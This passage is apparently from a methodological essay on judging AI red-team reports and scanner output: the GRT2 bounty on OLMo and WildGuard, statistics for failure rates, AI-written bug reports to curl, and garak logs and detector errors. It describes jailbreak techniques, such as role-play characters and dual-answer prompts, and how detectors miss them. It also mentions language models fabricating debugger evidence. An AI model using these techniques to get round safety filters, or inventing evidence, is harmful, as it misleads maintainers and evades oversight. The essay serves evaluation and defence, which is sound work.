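A panel from the Allen Institute for AI and the UL Research Institutes treated each report as a small scientific paper. It began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. The panel returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. McGregor and colleagues write that the most common problem was that the reporter had demonstrated one example of a known failure mode. Like one missed spam email, a single successful jailbreak may fall within an error rate that the developer already accepts.

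One participant, a security engineer, kept submitting single prompts that produced harmful replies and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced two prize tiers: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. The small prize encouraged people to continue, but it also let them mass-produce jailbreaks and claim $50 for each. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required them to meet the $500 standard.

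The engineer was annoyed again, but after several discussions with the panel he produced systematic demonstrations and won two $500 bounties, plus a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The other $350 of his $2,350 total equals seven of the small bounties. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. They recommend that developers aim for systematic flaws but recognise single examples within limits.

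Another participant, a policy researcher, used ordinary questions to show that OLMo readily gave legal advice, sometimes with invented content. The documentation could be read as supporting this use, and the panel changed it to exclude legal advice. The evidence only had to show that a use the documentation seemed to allow was unsafe, so the researcher didn't need a jailbreak.

Most submissions concerned WildGuard, the filter that, as described earlier, asked OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a fixed refusal. To see how much this setting could matter, take an invented example in which WildGuard catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and OLMo answers the ten it misses. With a fixed refusal, the failure rate is 10%. If OLMo instead ignores the request to refuse in one case out of five, another 18 prompts get through and the rate is 28%. A reporter who measured 28% would have the correct failure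 rate for the system at the event, but the filter itself would have missed only 10% of the prompts. Many of the real reports directly or indirectly reflected this one setting, so the number of reports was a poor guide to the number of separate flaws.

### What a failure rate from a few tries is worth

Suppose a prompt fails in 3 of 10 tries. The observed rate is 30%, but a prompt with a true failure rate of either 15% or 50% would produce exactly three failures about one time in eight. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test.

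The Wilson interval is a good choice for small counts. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of tries, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 failures in 10 tries, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), breaks down at the extremes. After five failures in five tries, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if five tries had settled the matter.

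| Failures | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 13 in 20 (the library's chatbot) | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 in 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Ten tries are enough to show that a failure was not a freak event, but too few to show that a product exceeds its documented failure rate. The documentation for the malware classifier discussed earlier allows it to miss one malicious file in ten. A classifier that meets that limit will still miss three or more files in a fair sample of ten about 7% of the time. (The interval for three misses in ten starts just above 10%, but the formula is only approximate with so few tries.) If the classifier misses 300 files in a fair sample of 1,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

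The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, but in red-team data they often aren't. Suppose that a reporter writes ten jailbreaks and sends each one 100 times. Three of them work every time and the other seven never do, so there are 300 failures in 1,000 responses. A careless reporter would give the interval as 27% to 33%. But if the claim is about how often jailbreaks of this kind work, the reporter has tested only ten of them, and the interval is 11% to 60%, because the other 990 responses add almost nothing. The reporter should repeat a prompt to support a claim about that prompt, but writing more prompts usually helps more when the claim is about a kind of prompt.

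### Five failures out of 200

These calculations only work if the reporter includes the tries in which the model did not fail. Suppose someone sends a prompt 200 times, gets five failures, and submits those five transcripts without mentioning the other 195. The full record gives a failure rate of 2.5%, with an interval of about 1% to 6%. A recipient who takes the five transcripts for the whole test will calculate a rate of 100%, with an interval of 57% to 100%. The transcripts are genuine, but at a failure rate of 2.5%, a fair test of five tries would produce five failures only about once in 100 million tests.

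Even an honest reporter can present a misleading sample, because people experimenting with a chatbot tend to save the strange replies, discard the dull ones, and stop once they have enough examples. With enough attempts, anyone can collect five failures from a system that sometimes fails.

Testing by many people can have the same effect, even if each person who files a report includes every try. Suppose 495 people each send such a prompt ten times, again with a true failure rate of 2.5%. There is about a 56% chance that at least one of them sees three or more failures. If only that person files a report, the recipient reads accurately that the prompt failed 3 times in 10 and overestimates the failure rate by a factor of 12. The remedy is to settle on the prompt, run it again in new conversations, and count only the new results.

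GRT2's software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not mislead the panel by showing only the model's failures. Spot checks of the data caught several reports whose arguments didn't match what had happened.

The log didn't show which responses were failures. Participants had no way to label individual outputs as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgements in a free-text box, and the automatic scoring tools caused more confusion than they removed. McGregor and colleagues call manual labelling the most powerful feature a future event could add.

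### Machine-generated reports

Few recipients have a log like GRT2's, and many now receive reports written by language models. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The reports curl receives concern ordinary code, in which a crash is usually much easier to repeat than a chatbot's bad answer. They show which parts of checking a report stay hard even when randomness isn't the main difficulty.

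In the first five and a half years of curl's bug bounty, 15% of 477 reports described real vulnerabilities and another 19% described bugs that didn't affect security. In 2025 the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5%, as Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. Even if three people spent only half an hour each per report, they would work at least 30 hours for every real vulnerability.

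A log pasted into a vulnerability report proves little until someone else gets the same result, because a language model can produce convincing technical evidence as easily as it produces the claim. In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) debunks a report about a function that doesn't exist, which included an invented debugger session and described a crash that never happens.

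Stenberg first tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all showed signs of AI use, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. AI tools were improving at the same time as the bounty ended, so ending it may not explain the change. Other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as those for Ruby and Rails, also saw no comparable rise in reports during 2025, so money can't be the whole explanation.

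In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for security problems in source code. Each came with a reproducer, a file or set of steps that triggers the problem. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something real, but most of those failed on what the GRT2 rubric calls significance. curl had recently adopted a stricter standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which probably explains part of the gap between real problems and confirmed vulnerabilities.

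Human checking before submission may help. AISLE (2026), which sells AI-based security analysis, says in its own press release that curl accepted as valid 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August. "Valid" may be a looser standard than "confirmed vulnerability". Still, Stenberg praises the accuracy of AISLE's findings in the same release and mentions the "team of skilled humans" behind them.

Programmes have responded by demanding more proof, though they don't agree on what counts:

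- **Google** announced in March 2026 that its bounty programme for open-source software would require better proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically feeds programs unusual inputs to make them fail. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that some AI-generated submissions had invented the way to trigger a bug.
- **Nextcloud**, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments. It accepts only reports that the reporter has checked by hand and can support with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.
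- **Intigriti**, a bug bounty platform, tells reporters to check every step themselves and to show that the attack works on the product as its maker intends people to configure it. In *How to use AI for improved vulnerability report writing* (Ayoub, 2026), the platform warns about an AI-written attack on a firewall that succeeds only because nobody switched on the firewall's rules.
- **curl** asks for short explanations in the reporter's own words, and its security team then investigates the claim. curl's policy rules out rewards altogether.

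Nextcloud's screenshots are the weakest of these because they are easy to fake. A reproduction in OSS-Fuzz is much better because, like GRT2's log, it comes from a system the reporter doesn't control. Intigriti's rule addresses the WildGuard problem, in which a real failure occurred in a different configuration from the one people think they are discussing.

Google's open-source bug bounty still received too many invalid reports after it asked for better proof, and it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Three weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the AI-assisted reports curl receives are typically accurate, though much too wordy. Both accounts can be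 right, since they describe different programmes. Neither justifies accepting or rejecting a report because of who or what wrote it.

An AI developer can borrow most of these rules, except that confirming a failure means checking its rate over new tries instead of rerunning it once. It is harder to decide whether a failure is significant. Google runs a separate bounty for flaws in generative AI, and about one report in six led to a fix, a rate similar to that of its other programmes. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company calls reproducibility "key" and says that natural-language inputs make it harder to define a valid bug.

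### When one output is enough

When an output is bad enough, how often it recurs arguably doesn't matter. If a chatbot prints a stranger's medical record, its developer shouldn't wait for another 19 tries before acting. The curl project already handles reports differently depending on severity. Since 26 October 2026, it has dealt with low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public and kept high and critical ones private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

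The objection is strongest for harms that nobody can undo. A leaked password or medical record stays leaked, and once one person extracts usable instructions for a weapon, thousands can copy them. A low failure rate gives little protection, because an attacker can automate the tries. If a prompt works once in 1,000 tries, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. An AI agent can also do irreversible harm with a single failure, such as deleting a company's only backup.

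The same holds for child sexual abuse material, for the legal reasons given earlier, and for rare but dangerous errors in a product with many users. If a health chatbot recommends a lethal dose in one of every 100,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, about ten people a day receive that advice. A tester who ran 1,000 conversations would probably not see the error.

The objection fails for the library's opening hours. One wrong answer causes a wasted trip, so the library can find out how common the mistake is before it rebuilds anything. The objection also fails for some serious harms that a single output cannot reveal. Suppose a model writes a lukewarm job reference for a woman. Discrimination would be a serious flaw, but showing that the model treats women worse than comparable men requires comparing many references.

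Even for the worst harms, someone has to check that the output is what it appears to be. A model can invent a medical record as easily as a court case, and its recipe for a poison may not work. GRT2's panel sometimes had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, and it could consult subject experts on hard cases. Reporters' own severity ratings are a poor substitute for this checking. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

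How much evidence a developer needs also depends on the planned response. One authentic leak of a medical record is enough to justify switching off the feature for an afternoon, searching the logs and starting a proper test. Permanently blocking every question about medicine doses requires more evidence, because people with legitimate questions would lose their answers. Before doing that, the developer should know how often the chatbot gets doses wrong and which questions cause the errors.

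## What a timestamped scanner record shows

At GRT2, the organisers controlled the log, but whoever runs a scanner usually controls its log, as well as the computer and the clock. Suppose a fictional supplier repairs the chatbot of the fictional Fernhill Library, runs garak and sends the library a report. The report gives a start time of 10:00 on 1 September 2026, covers 20 probes and lists no hits. The supplier concludes that the chatbot on the library's website withstands these attacks.

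The supplier could report the scan honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The file records what one program did on the supplier's computer, and the supplier needs several more assumptions to draw a conclusion about the chatbot that visitors use.

### What garak writes to disk

A garak run produces three files: a full report with one JSON entry per line, an HTML summary, and a hit log that contains only the attempts with hits. The full report is the one worth keeping because the other two are incomplete.

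A sample run in garak's *Reading the results* shows how a record starts and ends. The run tests GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a single probe designed to provoke profanity. The first line on the screen gives the scanner's version, 0.9.0.6, and the start time, 2023-07-24T11:36:33.959494. The name of the report file follows, which by default includes a long random identifier for the run. The last line gives a duration of 11.90 seconds, so the run ended at about 11:36:46.

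That start time is precise to a millionth of a second but has no time zone. The same is true of the October 2026 version line in garak's command-line reference. Local times range from 12 hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to 14 hours ahead, so a reader who doesn't know where the computer was can only place the start within a 26-hour window.

Inside the file, an opening entry repeats the version, start time and run identifier. Another, called "start_run setup", holds the settings. The attempts follow, each with its own identifier and a status:

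- **0** means that garak has not sent the prompt.
- **1** means that the target has responded but no detector has scored the response.
- **2** means that the entry has both a response and a score.

According to garak's *attempt*, an entry holds the prompt, its responses, the probe's name and goal, and every detector's score for each response. The documented fields don't include a time. If the developer replaces the model during an overnight scan, the reader can't tell from these fields which model produced which responses.

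After each pairing of a probe with a detector, garak adds an evaluation entry with the number of responses that passed and the number evaluated. The summary shows these counts, which are hard to interpret without the settings. The default of ten responses per prompt mentioned earlier comes from garak's older guides, but the current configuration file in garak's reference has five. With five responses per prompt, a row marked 840/840 would come from 168 prompts instead of 84.

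The settings can also come from several places. Options on the command line override a configuration file for the run, which overrides a file for the whole machine, which overrides garak's built-in values. So the same command can run different scans on two computers. A supplier who sends only the command, or only the configuration file, hasn't shown which settings garak used.

The threshold for a hit is one of those settings, and it differs between tools. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, part of the manual for another red-teaming tool, lists a default cutoff of 0.3, so a score of 0.4 would count as a breach there but a pass under garak's default of 0.5.

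### Seventeen out of twenty

In the profanity example, one detector checks for insults that refer to animals and passes all 20 responses. Another checks for insults about mental disability and passes 17 of 20. garak marks the second row as a failure, with a 15% failure rate.

Both detectors scored the same 20 responses, so adding the rows together to get 37 passes out of 40 would count every response twice. garak does pool counts this way in one part of its digest, a summary entry at the end of the full report, where the total counts evaluations, not responses. If two detectors each score 100 responses, and one flags ten while the other flags none, the pooled result is 190 passes out of 200, or 95%, even though one detector flagged 10% of the responses.

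The row also doesn't show how varied the test was. If the run used the default of ten responses per prompt, the 20 responses came from two prompts, and all three hits could belong to one of them. The attempt entries would show which prompt produced each response and let a reader check whether the flagged words were insults at all.

Even if all 20 responses were independent, the Wilson interval for three failures in 20 responses would be 5% to 36%. garak wouldn't print an interval for this sample because it requires at least 30 responses. For larger samples it uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. If a detector flags ten of 100 responses, the program draws 100 responses at random from those 100, returning each one before drawing the next, and calculates the hit rate. It repeats this 10,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the rates, which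 leaves an interval of about 5% to 16%.

The method is unreliable for clean scans. If none of the 100 responses is a hit, none of the 10,000 redraws contains a hit either, so a plain bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson formula gives 0% to 3.7% for the same data. A zero-width interval beside a clean result is therefore uninformative.

According to garak's documentation, the intervals also account for detector errors if measurements of the detector's performance are available. Otherwise, they are calculated as if the detector were perfect. Some of garak's detectors have no such measurements. The documentation also doesn't mention any allowance for repeated responses to the same prompt. At the current default number of responses per prompt, six prompts are enough to reach the minimum of 30 responses.

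### Scores compared with other models

The HTML summary gives absolute scores, which are pass rates, and relative scores, which compare the target with other models. According to garak's *Calibration*, garak's developers scan a "bag" of recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from any provider, and calculate the average pass rate and standard deviation for each pairing of probe and detector. The relative score, or Z-score, is the target's pass rate minus that average, divided by the standard deviation.

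Suppose the models in the bag pass a probe 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A target that passes 55% of the time gets a Z-score of +1.5, which garak describes as "much better than average", even though the target fails on 45% of its responses. A target with a high pass rate can also get a poor Z-score if nearly every other model does even better.

The summary converts both scores into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). By default, a group of probes gets the grade of its weakest member, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious failure. The operator can choose the mean or median instead, though garak's guidance is against this because averages hide a lot of information. The operator can also leave the details of modules that pass every test out of the HTML page. Someone who reads only that page may then be unable to tell whether a missing probe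 ran and got no hits or never ran.

garak's own list of frequently asked questions is blunter about all these numbers. To the question of whether the results have scientific validity, garak answers "No", and explains that a higher pass rate is better but that scores from different probes aren't comparable.

### Failed requests and empty replies

Some requests never get an answer, perhaps because the connection drops or the service refuses them. When the target's system fails permanently, garak's connector can return None, Python's value for missing data (garak). In *update detectors to reflect immutable attempt prompt*, jmartin-tech (2025) adapted the detectors to handle these missing responses, and garak's maintainers adopted the change in October 2025.

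Current versions of garak count responses that they can't score under "nones" and leave them out of the total. This is better than counting them as passes, but it can still mislead. If a scan sends 1,000 requests, 400 fail and the other 600 draw acceptable responses, the result is 600 out of 600, the same as if the scan had sent only 600 requests and all had passed. Only the "nones" count shows that 40% of the requests went unscored.

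The missing 40% of requests may also be the most important. If the service blocked the most dangerous prompts before they reached the model, and the same block protects the library's website, the failed requests are evidence in the product's favor. They show nothing about the product if the supplier's account had hit its usage limit. Both cases can produce the same count, so the supplier has to find out why the requests failed.

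An empty string is a reply with no text, not a missing response, and garak's detectors score it like any other reply. In garak's *Basic test*, the silent dummy target and the dummy detector that passes everything, both described earlier, produce 80 passes out of 80, though the documentation's explanation below the log gives the score as 10/10. A real detector that searches for forbidden words would also pass all of those replies.

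The self-test took 1.62 seconds, or about 20 milliseconds per reply. A long scan of a hosted model that finishes at that speed is worth checking, although garak can send many requests at once. The simplest check is to open the full report and read some of the responses.

Real products return empty replies too. Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, warns customers that empty replies can lead to misclassification, and suggests token limits as one possible cause of them. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. garak's basic connector limits each response to 150 tokens by default. If the website's chatbot can write longer answers, the scan may cut off a reply before it reaches the harmful part, and the detector will score only the harmless beginning.

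Strands Agents' *Reading the report* says that an attack that ended in an error always has its "passed" field set to true, so users must check a separate "state" field. Anyone who relied on "passed" alone would count every error as a successful defence.

### From the file to the website

Assume that the supplier's 20 probes ran properly and that the detectors judged every response correctly, which is a large assumption in itself. The supplier's conclusion then rests on seven premises:

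| Premise | What the start time contributes |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the file | Nothing, since an editor can leave the time as it is |
| The computer's clock was right | Nothing, since the time comes from that clock |
| The target named in the file gave the responses | Nothing |
| Its settings matched those of the website's chatbot | Nothing |
| The run finished | Nothing by itself, but some support together with an end time |
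| The supplier didn't choose the one clean run out of several | Nothing, unless the library can also see the times of the other runs |
| Nothing relevant has changed since | The date from which to look for changes |

The library can use the timestamp to ask which version of the chatbot was live on 1 September and what the supplier changed afterwards. It can't do more with the time alone, and the other premises need their own evidence.

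### Showing that nobody changed the file

The full report is plain text, so anyone with a text editor can delete a hit and adjust the totals to match. Other programs can also write the format. For example, ai-blackteam, a separate testing tool, exports its results as garak files with a start time and run identifier. Its sample file identifies the source by giving the scanner's version as "0.0.0-ai-blackteam-export", but someone could edit that text too.

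Some of garak's own tools modify reports for legitimate reasons. One recalculates the confidence intervals in an old report. It normally writes a new file, but with one option it replaces the original. The supplier should therefore preserve the original before processing it. The command-line reference lists no option for sealing a report, so the supplier needs other software for that. (Attempts can include a checksum, but it covers an attached file such as an image, not the report.)

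The usual seal starts with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the supplier emails the hash to the library on 1 September and the file in October, the library can calculate the file's hash and compare the two to check that the file hasn't changed since 1 September. A hash stored next to the file can't show this, because anyone who edits the file can calculate a new hash and replace the old one.

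A digital signature links the file to the supplier. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The library then knows that someone holding the supplier's key approved this exact file. But if an employee removed three hits before signing, the signature would still be valid for the edited version.

Neither method proves the date, because the supplier controls its own clock. RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, describes how to get the date from a third party. The supplier sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. The authority never sees the report. Anyone who trusts the authority can later confirm that the file existed by that time.

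The timestamp sets only the latest possible date for the file. If the supplier ran the scan on 1 September and got the timestamp five minutes later, it had little time to edit the file, but if it waited until 1 October, it had a month. The file could even be years old when the authority stamps it. To set an earliest date, the library can choose a random phrase on 1 September and ask the supplier to include it in one of the prompts. A report that contains the phrase can't have been complete before then, although the supplier could still have pasted in older responses to the other prompts.

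### Runs that nobody hears about

A genuine report can mislead if the supplier made several and shared only the best. Suppose the chatbot gives a bad response 0.5% of the time and each scan collects 200 independent responses. A single scan has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of finding no bad responses. If the supplier runs five scans, the chance that at least one finds none is 90%. The library would see only that scan's 200 responses, while all five scans together would contain about five bad responses in 1,000.

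A supplier can report a misleading clean scan without intending to deceive anyone. It might run a scan, find a hit, adjust the system prompt and scan again, which is a proper use of testing. If the adjustment did nothing, the second scan still has a 37% chance of being clean, and the supplier may believe it has fixed the problem.

A supplier can produce a clean report much more easily by selecting results for individual probes than by selecting whole runs. garak includes a tool that combines several reports on the same target, and garak's *analyze* describes a sensible use for it, assembling a report after running one probe at a time. If 20 probes each collect 100 responses with the same 0.5% failure rate, the chance of a clean run across all 20 is about 1 in 23,000. But each probe has a 61% chance of being clean, so a supplier who repeats only the probes with hits needs an average of about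 33 probe runs to assemble a clean report, fewer than the 40 in two full scans.

A supplier can sign and timestamp every scanner run and still show only one. The library can guard against this by making the supplier commit to a plan before the first scan. The supplier sends the library the configuration, the list of probes, the number of runs and the rule for repeating a failed run. After each run, it sends the hash of the report, whatever the result. The library can later ask for any of those reports and check it against the hash.

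Some reports contain prompts and responses too dangerous to circulate, so the supplier may prefer to keep the archive sealed. The supplier then calculates a hash for each report, combines these into a single hash for the whole archive, and publishes only the combined hash. If it combines the hashes in a tree structure, it can later show that a particular report was in the archive without revealing the rest.

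The archive proves that the supplier hasn't changed or removed any of its contents since the timestamp, but not that the supplier included every run. To check that, the library needs a record that the supplier doesn't control, such as the model provider's bill. If the agreed scans needed 2,000 requests and the test account made 10,000, the supplier should be able to explain the other 8,000. A supplier could still hide runs by using a second account, so for an important decision it is better to have someone else run the scan.

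### Which model gave the answers

garak reads the type and name of the target from what the operator enters. For a service with its own web address, the operator can supply the address and a name separately, and garak's example uses the name "example service". If the supplier's test system and the library's website both go by "fernhill-chatbot", the name in the report fits either one.

The default settings make a mismatch likely. Unless the operator or a probe replaces it, garak's system prompt is "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt". A supplier who connects garak directly to the underlying model and leaves this prompt unchanged does not test the library's instructions, its filters or the connection to the timetable. Scanning the address that the website uses, with the same instructions, and keeping a copy of those instructions with the report would be more informative.

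Even an accurate name may not identify one model, because a developer can update the model behind a general-purpose name. Some developers also give each fixed version its own name, so customers can request it. An example in garak's *report (AVID)* uses a scan of "gpt-3.5-turbo-0613", where the last four digits stand for 13 June. If the supplier pins the chatbot to such a version and scans that version, an update to the general-purpose name won't affect the chatbot or the scan.

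Pinning depends on the developer's promise, though, because customers can't inspect the model behind the service. The developer might keep the weights fixed while changing a filter or the software that runs the model. Developers also eventually retire pinned versions. With an open model, the supplier can download the weights, record their hash and run the same file for both the scan and the website. This gives much stronger evidence about the model, but the supplier still has to record the system prompt and the rest of the setup.

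The library can also check from outside whether the model on its website behaves like the one in the scan. To do this, it compares the website's responses with those of a reference, such as a pinned version or an open model that the library runs itself. For example, it could ask both systems the same yes/no question 100 times. If the reference answers "yes" 60 times and the website's model 40 times, the library pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and compares the number of "yes" answers in each. If it repeats this a few thousand times, fewer than one in 100 splits will have a gap of 20 or more, so the difference between the two systems is unlikely to be chance. Statisticians call this a permutation test, and it also works for longer responses, given some way to measure how much two sets of texts differ.

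The test detects a difference but not its cause, which could be a new model, a changed system prompt or a changed temperature. The cause hardly matters to the library, since any of these changes makes the system a different target from the one the supplier scanned. False alarms are more of a nuisance. If the library runs the test every week and treats any result with a probability below 5% as a change, it should expect two or three a year.

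A test that finds no significant difference proves less. If an update makes the model reveal private data in one response out of 1,000, a sample of 100 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no such leak. The supplier could also route the library's test questions to one model and visitors' questions to another. If the developer offers no pinned version and keeps the weights private, the library can only compare today's responses with ones it saved earlier. This comparison can reveal a change since the first sample, but not whether the first sample came from the model the supplier scanned.

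Hardware can provide more direct evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, calculate a hash of what they loaded there and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. In an attestable audit, an auditor could load the model and the test into this area, and the processor would sign a statement that links the exact test code, the exact weights and the result. The audit can run without the developer showing the auditor its weights or the auditor revealing the prompts in advance.

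Readers of such an audit have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area. The audit also covers only the copy of the model inside that area. To show that the result applies to the chatbot on the website, the supplier would have to run the public service on similar hardware and let visitors check that it uses the same weights, instructions and filters. A small library's supplier is unlikely to offer this soon.

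### Changes after the scan

Once the library knows what the supplier tested and when, it can ask what has changed since. For a chatbot, it should check the model version, system prompt, filters, connected tools and any documents the chatbot reads. Even if the supplier hasn't changed the software, a librarian may have uploaded a new timetable with a different layout.

It helps when a test report states that its results apply to a particular time and configuration. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, describes 41 patterns of risky behaviour in language models and calls the results a "time- and configuration-bound snapshot". The tests ran from 20 August to 10 September 2025 (UTC), with the providers' default settings and a fresh session for each trial. Schwarz also names the four models. Three are commercial services, so repeating those tests depends on what the providers still offer. The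 fourth, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, ran on a local computer, and anyone with the same file can test the same weights years later.

A start time on 1 September, even if certain, would be weaker evidence than this. The supplier's report should state when the scan started and ended, with the time zone, and list the settings that could change. A correct date does not establish how long the result stays useful.

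### What DefectDojo leaves out

Many companies import scanner results into a system such as DefectDojo, which collects findings from different security tools, rather than reading the logs directly. DefectDojo's importer for NVIDIA's scanner reads only the hit log. It combines all hits with the same probe, target and detector into a single finding and records the number of hits.

DefectDojo would not show the 17 acceptable responses in the profanity example, because they were never in the hit log. It would show one finding with three occurrences. Three hits in 20 responses and three hits in 3,000 would look the same, although the failure rates are 15% and 0.1%. A reader therefore couldn't calculate the failure rate or its confidence interval from DefectDojo's record.

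The importer also assigns a severity, which garak does not measure. It starts from the detector's score, which mostly reflects whether the detector classified the attack as successful. It then raises the severity by one level for jailbreaks, code execution and similar attacks, and lowers it by one level for families such as toxicity and misleading claims. Many garak detectors only look for particular words and give every match the maximum score of 1.0, so most hits end up near the top of the scale. A mild insult can therefore get a high severity by matching a word on the list.

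The importer similarly chooses a CWE category based on the probe's family. A probe's name shows what kind of attack the scanner sent but not what caused the failure. DefectDojo's documentation calls the mapping a starting point.

When a team scans the same target again, DefectDojo matches findings by the probe, its goal and the target's name. It ignores the prompt and response, which can differ in each run, so that the same weakness doesn't appear as a new finding every time. This makes repairs easier to track, but if the supplier uses one name for both its test system and the live website, DefectDojo may combine findings from the two.

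A clean scan creates no findings, so in DefectDojo's list it looks the same as a scan that failed on every request or one that nobody ran. The supplier in the library's case would need the full report to prove even that garak had sent any prompts.

### What the AVID export keeps

garak's own converter for AVID, the AI vulnerability database discussed earlier, works from the full report. It reads information about the target, the evaluation results and the average pass rate for each probe. The records can therefore include results from probes with no hits, and a reader can see how often the target passed instead of only how often it failed.

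An average can still hide a failure. The two profanity rows described earlier had pass rates of 100% for one detector and 85% for the other, which average 92.5%. Adding a third detector with no hits on the same responses would raise the average to 95%. A 95% average could also come from 20 responses or 20,000, so it should always appear with the original counts.

AVID classifies its reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An "issue" relies on one or a few samples, while a "measurement" reports a quantitative evaluation. A garak report that includes its totals could support a measurement. If the same scan passed through DefectDojo, only a few examples would remain, without the totals, so it would be closer to an issue.

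In the AVID records, a standard sentence describes the target as a model with a given name and source, evaluated by garak. The converter copies the name and source from the settings entry, so the name the supplier chose ends up in a record that looks more official than the original log. One version of the converter couldn't find that entry and crashed. A fix proposed in November 2025 made it look for "start_run setup" instead of "config" (garak). The crash was probably better than producing a record without a target, which would have been useless.

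garak's analysis tools generally expect a report from the same version of garak, and compatibility with older files isn't guaranteed. The supplier should therefore archive the full report with the scanner's version and configuration, and put its hash in any record it sends to DefectDojo or AVID. A reader who doubts the converted finding can then ask for the original and check that it is the right file.

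## Detector errors and comparisons between scans

The full report shows each response next to the detector's score, so a reader can check the detector as well as the target. Detectors can miss a true failure or flag an acceptable response, but the supplier's conclusion about the Fernhill chatbot depended on the detectors always being right. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. Without both numbers, a reader can't tell how far a reported attack success rate is from the true one, or whether two scans differ because of the targets or because of the detectors.

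### How detectors go wrong

Some of these mistakes come down to a single word or punctuation mark. Brokman and colleagues, whose 2024 comparison of scanners came up earlier, give an example in which a model playing a role announced that it was willing to write "unethical content". Giskard's text-matching detector took the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and passed the response. In another example, garak told a model to play a character called ANTI-DAN and searched the reply for that name followed by a colon. The model wrote "ANTI-DAN here!" without the colon, so garak recorded no hit. (The reply then promised caution and safety, so it is a failure only if playing the character counts as one.)

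Model-based detectors make less predictable mistakes. One of PyRIT's prompts instructed the target to give two answers to the same question, one ordinary and one unrestricted. The target refused in the first answer and complied in the second. The detector identified the requested information in the second answer, but rated the whole response acceptable on the grounds that any refusal was enough.

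Giskard made the opposite mistake with a model that had correctly refused to explain how to hack into a school's computers. Before the test, another language model had written a list of requirements for a good answer, including a way for users to report problems. The refusal didn't include one, so the detector marked it as a failure.

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) describe two more false positives in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* In the first, a model was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent, but it warned parents of the danger instead. A detector that searches the start of a response for stock refusal phrases found none and reported a successful jailbreak. In the second, a model was asked about secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's devices. It replied "Certainly" and explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. A model-based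 detector counted this as a success, although the reply was about defending against a theft.

### The first comparison of scanners

Brokman and colleagues believe that theirs was the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval (a Meta tool that mainly tests models that write code) against the models Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The scanners sent about 5,000 prompts. The researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand and compared their labels with the detectors' verdicts. They left out responses with an ambiguous outcome, which are probably the hardest for detectors to classify, so the error rates on a full scan may well be higher.

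The paper reports an error rate of up to 37% for garak. The matching entry in the results is for a group of prompts called "context and continuation", sent to Command R. The paper describes the 37% both as the error rate "in detecting successful attacks" and as the misclassification of attacks. The first description could mean the share of successful attacks that garak missed, while the second could mean the share of all its verdicts that were wrong. Since the paper doesn't report sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately, a reader can't use the 37% to correct a scan's results.

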